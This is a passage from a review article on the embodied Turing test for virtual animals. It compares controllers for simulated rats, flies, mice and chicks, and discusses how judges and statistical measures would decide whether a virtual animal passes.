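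In 2024, Aldarondo and colleagues addressed this by training networks to make the same virtual body copy the recorded movements of real rats. Activity in the artificial network predicted activity recorded in the rats' motor cortex and striatum, two brain regions involved in movement. The network had learned to calculate the forces needed to produce a desired movement, so these regions may do the same calculation. This comparison goes beyond the embodied Turing test, which considers only behaviour. However, the virtual rat, like the virtual fly, was given recorded movements to follow.

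A newer system, MIMIC-MJX, speeds up imitation learning by running many simulations in parallel on graphics processors. Ramalingasetty and colleagues (2024) gave a virtual mouse detailed muscles and reflexes. It could trot, but each version of the model worked at one fixed speed and could not change gait.

*Mus siliconus* (Oota, Yokota and Mori, 2026) proposes a more complete virtual mouse. It would combine X-ray scans of the skeleton with images of muscles and tendons, add a simple model of nerve activity, and give the animal a sense of touch, including in its whiskers. Touch is a useful addition because mice rely on it to explore. The mouse is still a design, and the paper reports no simulated behaviour.

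### A rat with a built-in spinal cord

Bhattasali and colleagues took a different approach to natural movement. Their controller, Rat NCAP, includes a model of the spinal cord circuits that produce walking in mammals, based on decades of experiments, and does not copy recorded movements.

In this model, each leg has one unit that bends it and another that straightens it. The two inhibit each other, so they are active in turn and produce a stepping rhythm. Other neurons link the legs, some making them alternate and others making them move together. A single command from the brainstem sets the speed. The researchers tuned the rhythm to match a rat's timing and then froze it, so training changed only how the circuit uses sensory feedback and how it turns the rhythm into movement. The model received simple rewards for matching one of six target speeds between zero and one metre per second, and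 for good posture when standing.

The circuit moves each joint through a pair of opposing muscles, which act like springs. The turning force on a joint at angle $q$ is

$$\tau = a_{\text{ext}}k_{\text{ext}}(q_{\text{ext}}-q)+a_{\text{flx}}k_{\text{flx}}(q_{\text{flx}}-q)$$

where each $a$ is how strongly the circuit activates a muscle, each $k$ is that muscle's stiffness, and $q_{\text{ext}}$ and $q_{\text{flx}}$ are the angles towards which the two muscles pull. Activating one muscle more than the other moves the joint, while activating both together makes it stiffer. This arrangement tracked the target speeds better than the three simpler ones the team tried, including direct control of the force at each joint.

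The virtual rat stands, walks, trots and bounds. Although it trained only at fixed speeds, it changes from one gait to the next as the brainstem command rises. Like a real rat, it speeds up mainly by keeping each foot on the ground for less time. But its steps are longer than a real rat's at medium speeds, and its knees and elbows bend less as the legs swing forward.

The team also switched off two types of neuron that make the virtual rat's left and right legs alternate, and the rat changed from trotting to bounding. Mice without these neurons also cannot trot, and bounding is their only coordinated gait. When the researchers gradually reduced the neurons' activity, the virtual rat kept trotting until about 35% of the activity remained, and was bounding by the time it fell to about 10%. Biologists could test this prediction in living animals.

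Zador and colleagues predicted that knowledge of neural circuits would help people design better controllers. Rat NCAP partly supports this prediction. Standard neural networks controlling the same body had similar or somewhat lower scores, but they held unnatural postures and moved strangely. An engineer who only wanted the rat to reach a certain speed would gain little from the spinal circuits. The circuits matter much more for the embodied Turing test, because a judge would notice the strange gait.

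It is less clear that built-in circuits work better than imitation. Bhattasali and colleagues suggest comparing Rat NCAP with a controller trained by imitation on the same body, but have not yet done so. Imitation needs recordings of each behaviour, whereas their approach needs a detailed understanding of the circuit behind it. Walking suits their approach because biologists understand its circuits unusually well. Rat NCAP cannot yet turn, rear, jump or groom, and they expect these behaviours to need further circuits.

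The two approaches can also work together. Vaxenburg and colleagues started their flight controller with a recorded wing-beat pattern, so the network only had to learn corrections, which greatly shortened training.

### Monkeys and people

Researchers have often used models of primate bodies to study parts of movement. Marin Vargas and colleagues (2024) used a simulated skeleton and muscles to replay recordings of a primate reaching for things. This let them estimate the signals from stretch sensors in the muscles and test ideas about what the brain learns from those signals. Because the movements came from recordings, the study does not show that an artificial controller can reach like a monkey.

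Human models are often used in medical research. Bruel and colleagues (2022) used a simulated pair of legs controlled by reflexes to find which nerve or muscle problems could make patients walk on their toes or heels. MyoSuite lets researchers train controllers for simulated human muscles, and Cotton (2025) trained human models to imitate recorded movement at the level of joints and muscles. These are useful components of a virtual primate, but a primate-level test would also have to cover the hands and the social behaviour that primates depend on.

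### What the models leave out

None of these virtual animals builds a nest, forages like a wild animal or cares for young. These are the gaps that Zador and colleagues pointed to in 2023.

Virtual animals have come closer to foraging than to nest building or caring for young. The virtual rat has searched a maze, and Eon's fly finds a banana. In the wild, an animal also has to decide whether it is hungry enough to risk meeting a predator, remember where it found food before, and leave a place where the food has run out. Nest building requires an animal to handle twigs, grass or mud, which break or change shape, whereas most current simulators treat objects as rigid. Caring for young requires at least two animals that respond to each other over days or weeks, and the only social behaviour among these models is one fly chasing another.

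Another gap is the length of time involved. Zador and colleagues wanted tests of memory over periods as long as an animal's life, whereas the virtual fly learned to walk from clips that last about a third of a second on average.

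## How a pass would be judged

The 2023 article gives two standards for a pass. In the abstract, Zador and colleagues ask for artificial animals with skills "akin to their living counterparts", while in a figure caption they ask for behaviour that is "indistinguishable" from the living animal's. An artificial animal can meet one standard and fail the other. An artificial beaver that built a sound dam in half the usual time and never dropped a branch would have at least a beaver's skill, but anyone who knew beavers could tell it wasn't real. Another might gnaw and carry branches so convincingly that nobody could tell it from a real beaver in a one-minute video, yet build dams that leak.

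The article is clearer about the materials for a test, such as recordings of real animals and standardised challenges, than about how to judge it. It doesn't specify who or what judges, for how long, on which behaviours, or how often a judge may be right before the candidate fails. Research groups can also tune each species' test to their own interests, such as movement, memory or social life. Two groups could therefore both announce that a virtual mouse had passed after testing quite different things.

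*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) restates the criterion and adds that the judge observes the animal in a virtual environment. Researchers could then replay a real animal's recorded movements on the same simulated body that the AI controls, so that judges could not use fur or lighting to tell the two apart. Butz, Hafner and Lanillos (2026), in *Building a robotic self*, also rely on an outside observer, and sketch embodied Turing tests of complex problem-solving and of the ability to work out what others are thinking.

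The choice of threshold alone can decide whether a system passes, as it does in conversational tests. According to *React to This (RTT)* (Zhang, Etesam and Lim, 2025), judges in the GPT-4 study by Jones and colleagues took the program for a person in 54% of five-minute conversations and took real people for people in 67%. GPT-4 passes if judges must do no better than chance, but fails if it must seem human as often as humans do.

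### Expert judges and worm statistics

In 2005, the computer scientist David Harel proposed a "Turing-like test" for biological models, with more demanding judges. Experts on a species would question two hidden sources, a laboratory that studies the real organism and a computer model of it, and try to tell which was which. They could ask about anything the laboratory could measure, including processes inside the body, so behaviour would be only part of the test. A pass would be provisional, because a later experiment might expose a difference.

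OpenWorm, an open-science project to simulate *C. elegans*, took up Harel's idea. Its contributors wrote software that measures a simulated worm's posture and movement with the same statistics biologists use on videos of real worms. Anyone can repeat the comparison, which is an advantage over a panel of experts, but it covers only the features somebody thought to measure.

### Chicks and machines with the same upbringing

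A test can also compare what machines and animals learn. *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition* (Pak, Lee and colleagues, 2023) builds on an earlier experiment with newborn chicks. The chicks hatched in darkness, then each spent a week alone in a chamber with a single virtual object, which rocked through 60 degrees on a screen. Chicks imprint on such an object and try to stay near it. Pak and colleagues raised 312 machines the same way in a virtual copy of the chamber. The machines learned by reinforcement learning and were rewarded only for sights that were new to them.

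Chicks and machines then chose between two screens. When one screen showed the familiar object and the other was blank, every chick preferred the object, but only 37% of the machines did. In a harder test, the familiar object usually appeared from a new angle, opposite an unfamiliar object shown from the old angle, so the unfamiliar object often looked more like what the subject had grown up with. Even then, 87% of the chicks recognised the familiar object, compared with 5% of the machines.

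Unlike the 2023 proposal, this test has a definite threshold. Pak and colleagues calculated how far individual chicks typically differed from the chick average, and called this range the "noise band". The machines would pass if their average fell inside it. The reasoning is that nobody can expect a machine to predict a chick's behaviour better than another chick does. But an average hides differences between individuals, and the machines differed from one another far more than the chicks did, so a fair test would also have to compare the spread.

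In a December 2024 follow-up, *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks*, networks trained on the chicks' visual experience did learn to recognise objects from new angles. Neither result concerns how realistically the machines moved. The 2023 machines could only turn and move forwards or backwards, so anyone watching could have told them apart from chicks.

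### What people go by

Zhang and colleagues use ordinary people as judges. In their test, each judge interacts without words with a robot or an on-screen character for one minute, then decides whether it was autonomous or a human was operating it remotely. An autonomous agent passes if most judges think a human was in control.

The researchers have so far tried this only with on-screen characters. Twenty adults met six of them, including a penguin, a banana and a toilet. The researchers told the participants that all the characters were autonomous, although a person was operating every one. Only eight of the 20 suspected that a person was operating any of them.

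The human-controlled characters would therefore have failed a test of whether they seemed human-controlled. The false briefing probably explains much of this, and Zhang and colleagues recommend that future studies include both human-controlled and program-controlled characters and ask people to tell them apart. Appearance also mattered, as four participants suspected that a person controlled the human-looking character, but nobody suspected this of the banana or the toilet. Some people took quick reactions as a sign of a human operator, while one took them as a sign of a program.

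Human judges of an artificial rat would have similar problems, and most people know much less about rat behaviour than about human behaviour. The test would at least have to show judges real rats' movements in the same way and count how often the judges recognised them as real.

### A virtual rat measured against real ones

Software can compare movements more precisely. The best recent example is SCAMPER, a system for controlling a virtual rat. *A latent control model for realistic rodent motion* introduced it in October 2026. Blake Richards and Bence Ölveczky, who co-wrote the 2023 article, helped to build it. Earlier virtual rats either moved naturally by copying recordings but had no goals of their own, or pursued goals but moved strangely. SCAMPER is meant to pursue goals and explore while moving like a rat.

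Its training has four stages. First, a network learns to make the virtual body reproduce 842 five-second recordings of real rats, about an hour in total. In the second stage, the system learns the same task using an encoder that compresses the body's current state and the next few target poses into 16 numbers, and a decoder that turns those numbers into turning forces at the joints. After that, anything that supplies suitable sets of 16 numbers can move the virtual body.

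SCAMPER has two sources for these numbers, and both work from the body's current state without any target poses. The "motion prior" trains together with the encoder, which is pushed towards numbers that the motion prior can predict. As a result, the motion prior mostly continues whatever the rat is already doing. The "behaviour prior" trains in the third stage, after the researchers freeze the encoder, so it has to match the encoder's numbers as they are. It captures more of the rat's switches between behaviours, such as from walking to rearing.

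In the final stage, a new network learns a particular task. At each step it chooses one of the two sources:

$$z_t=\begin{cases}m_t+\delta_t & \text{to pursue the goal}\\ b_t+\text{random noise} & \text{to explore}\end{cases}$$

Here $z_t$ is the set of 16 numbers sent to the decoder, $m_t$ comes from the motion prior, $b_t$ comes from the behaviour prior, and $\delta_t$ is a correction that the new network learns for the task. Exploring helps when rewards are rare. In one task, the virtual rat had to find treats in a round arena. When all the treats were far from its starting point, it succeeded only with both priors.

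SCAMPER still covers little of a rat's life. The recordings contain only simple behaviours (walking, rearing, sitting still and grooming). The virtual rat cannot see or hear, has only a simplified sense of smell, and has motors at its joints instead of muscles.

To test its realism, the researchers compared its gait with separate recordings of real rats on 18 measures, such as how long each foot stays on the ground and when it lands relative to the others. For each measure they calculated

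$$d=\frac{|\mu_{\text{real}}-\mu_{\text{virtual}}|}{\sigma_{\text{real}}}$$

where each $\mu$ is an average and $\sigma_{\text{real}}$ is the standard deviation across real strides. A distance of 1 means that the virtual rat's average is one standard deviation away from the real average. The table gives the mean distance over all 18 measures for SCAMPER, for the imitation system MIMIC-MJX, and for a controller trained from scratch without any recordings.

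| Controller | Walking | Trotting | Galloping |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCAMPER | 0.59 | 1.19 | 1.91 |
| MIMIC-MJX | 1.28 | 2.72 | 2.74 |
| Trained from scratch | 3.44 | 11.01 | 5.91 |

SCAMPER did best on every gait. Its trot and gallop are impressive despite the larger distances, because the training recordings contained neither.

For random exploration, the team instead used the virtual rat's own imitation of the recordings as the reference, because fitting the recordings directly to the virtual skeleton had made them jerky. This is a reasonable way to compare two controllers, but it cannot reveal how the virtual body itself moves differently from a real rat's.

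### What a distance of 0.59 means to a judge

Suppose a judge examines one stride, which is equally likely to be real or virtual, and knows how both kinds are distributed. Suppose also that every measure follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, with the same spread in real and virtual rats. The probability that an ideal judge is right is then

$$P=\Phi\!\left(\frac{d\sqrt{n}}{2}\right)$$

where $n$ is the number of independent measures, $d$ is the distance on each of them, and $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $x$. With one measure and a distance of 0.59, the judge is right about 62% of the time, which is not much better than guessing. With 18 independent measures, each 0.59 apart, the figure rises to about 89%. These percentages are an illustration under those assumptions, not a result of the SCAMPER paper.

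The real data fit the assumptions badly. Many of the 18 measures overlap. For example, a rat whose strides last longer also takes fewer steps per second, so the measures give a judge less information than 18 independent ones would. The spread also differs greatly between real and virtual rats. Real walking strides lasted 308 milliseconds on average, with a standard deviation of 91, while virtual ones lasted 332, with a standard deviation of 16.

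If the spreads were equal, stride duration would hardly help an ideal judge, who would be right about 55% of the time. With the actual spreads, and assuming bell curves, the judge would be right about 84% of the time, because a stride much shorter or longer than average is almost certainly real. The distance score doesn't reflect this because it ignores how much the virtual rat varies. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the virtual rat, though, because it had one target speed, while the real strides came from several animals and presumably a range of speeds.

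Some distances are also much larger than the average of 0.59. In real walking rats, the left front foot lands about a third of a cycle after the left hind foot. In the virtual rat the gap is nearly half a cycle, which gives a distance of 2.69. A person watching at normal speed might well miss this, so the virtual rat could pass with a human judge but fail a statistical test.

### A worm's connectome in a fly's body

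Even a perfect match in movement would not show that the controller works like the animal's brain. Bing Wen Brunton and colleagues at the University of Washington made this point with a deliberately absurd model in *The digital sphinx*, which eLife published with its reviews in August 2026. They had already started the project when Eon Systems claimed to have uploaded a fly, and they released a first version in response about two weeks later.

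The sphinx has a worm's brain and a fly's body. Brunton's team simulated the 302 neurons of *C. elegans* with fixed properties and connected them according to the worm's connectome. The worm network receives sensory signals from the fly's body, and an artificial network turns the activity of the worm's motor neurons into movements of the fly's legs. Although worms have no legs, the body realistically reproduced recorded fly walking after reinforcement learning adjusted this interface but not the worm network.

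The sphinx could pass a test of walking alone without revealing anything about a fly's brain. Benjamin Cowley, a researcher at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory who was not involved, told The Transmitter that even 300 neurons contain enough randomness for training to map their activity onto a fly's legs.

The three eLife reviewers agreed with the warning but had reservations about the evidence. Brunton and colleagues argued that a randomly connected network would have worked equally well, because all the learning happens in the interface, but they had not tested one. One reviewer asked them to do so, or to shuffle the worm's connections. The other two pointed out that worms crawl rhythmically, so the interface may have been using a real rhythm from the worm's circuits, in which case the worm's wiring would matter. One of them also suspected that the same trick would be harder for behaviours that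 are not rhythmic, such as navigating by sight, and asked how the team could have recognised that the model was meaningless if they had not built it that way.

The objection is strongest against short, narrow tests. Nobody has shown that a worm's connectome with a trained interface can reproduce a fly's full range of behavior, and the embodied Turing test is meant to cover much more than walking.

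In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) ran the kind of control the reviewers wanted, on a different model. They simulated 172,433 neurons from the connectome of a female fly's brain and nerve cord, without any training. Two fixed rules connect the network to a virtual body. One turns smells and approaching objects into activity in sensory neurons, and the other turns activity in the leg motor neurons into steps.

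The virtual fly had to get around walls to reach 32 odour sources across nine arenas. With the real wiring, it reached 95% of them. The team then shuffled which neurons connect to which, while keeping each neuron's number of connections and whether they excite or inhibit. This version reached only 18%. When the team replayed the original fly's leg commands with its senses switched off, it reached 2%. The fly's success therefore depended on both its specific wiring and its senses, and a trained interface could not have produced that success.

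But reaching the odour tests skill, not realistic movement, and the rule for stepping was written by hand. The model also gets some biology wrong. Activating a well-known steering neuron on one side turns a real fly towards that side, but turns the virtual fly away from it. The sphinx walks more convincingly than this fly, which may not move like a real fly at all. But the sphinx has the wrong brain, and the virtual fly's is much closer to a real fly's.

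### Matching the brain as well

In *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025) criticise the 2023 proposal for concentrating on behaviour, because very different internal processes can produce the same behaviour. Their NeuroAI Turing Test covers behaviour but also requires a model's internal activity to resemble a brain's as closely as one brain's resembles another's.

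The test compares two sets of distances:

$$\Delta_{\text{animals}}=\{M(X_i,X_j)\},\qquad \Delta_{\text{model}}=\{M(X_m,X_i)\}$$

Here $X_i$ and $X_j$ are recordings from two different animals, $X_m$ is the model's activity under the same conditions, and $M$ is whatever measure of difference the researchers choose. The model passes if a statistical test finds no difference between the two sets of distances and the model's distances are not systematically larger. A test on only a few animals can easily miss a real difference, so a poor model might pass for lack of data.

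By this standard, some models of single brain areas are already close to passing. The best models reach about 90% of the similarity found between animals in the mouse visual cortex and in a part of the monkey visual system that recognises objects, but they fall far short in a region at the front of the primate brain. No model of a whole brain is close to passing, partly because its behaviour would have to match too. Superhuman performance would also count against a model, because it would reveal that the model is a machine.

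Feather and colleagues recommend the same kind of comparison for behaviour, which would supply the threshold that the 2023 article lacks. For a virtual rat, researchers would measure how much the gaits of real rats differ from one another, then require the virtual rat's gait to differ from each of theirs by no more than that. SCAMPER's score uses the variation between strides instead, so it cannot show whether the virtual rat falls within the normal differences between individuals.

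### Which standard suits which aim

Whether behaviour is enough for a pass depends on what the test is for. Zador and colleagues want both to understand the principles of biological intelligence and to apply them in computers and robots.

A test of behaviour is enough for the second aim, because a robot's usefulness at building dams or foraging in unfamiliar places does not depend on whether its network resembles a brain. The abstract's standard of skill akin to an animal's suits this aim better than indistinguishability does, because engineers have no reason to copy an animal's mistakes, such as a beaver dropping branches.

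A complete model of an animal must reproduce its behaviour, but the sphinx shows why researchers who want to understand brains also have to check biological fidelity, by comparing internal activity or by changing the wiring and seeing what fails. Indistinguishable behaviour helps with comparing activity because, as the SCAMPER paper points out, a difference in neural activity might otherwise only reflect a difference in how the two bodies were moving. The virtual rat of Aldarondo and colleagues, whose network activity predicted activity in real rats' brains, was copying real movements.
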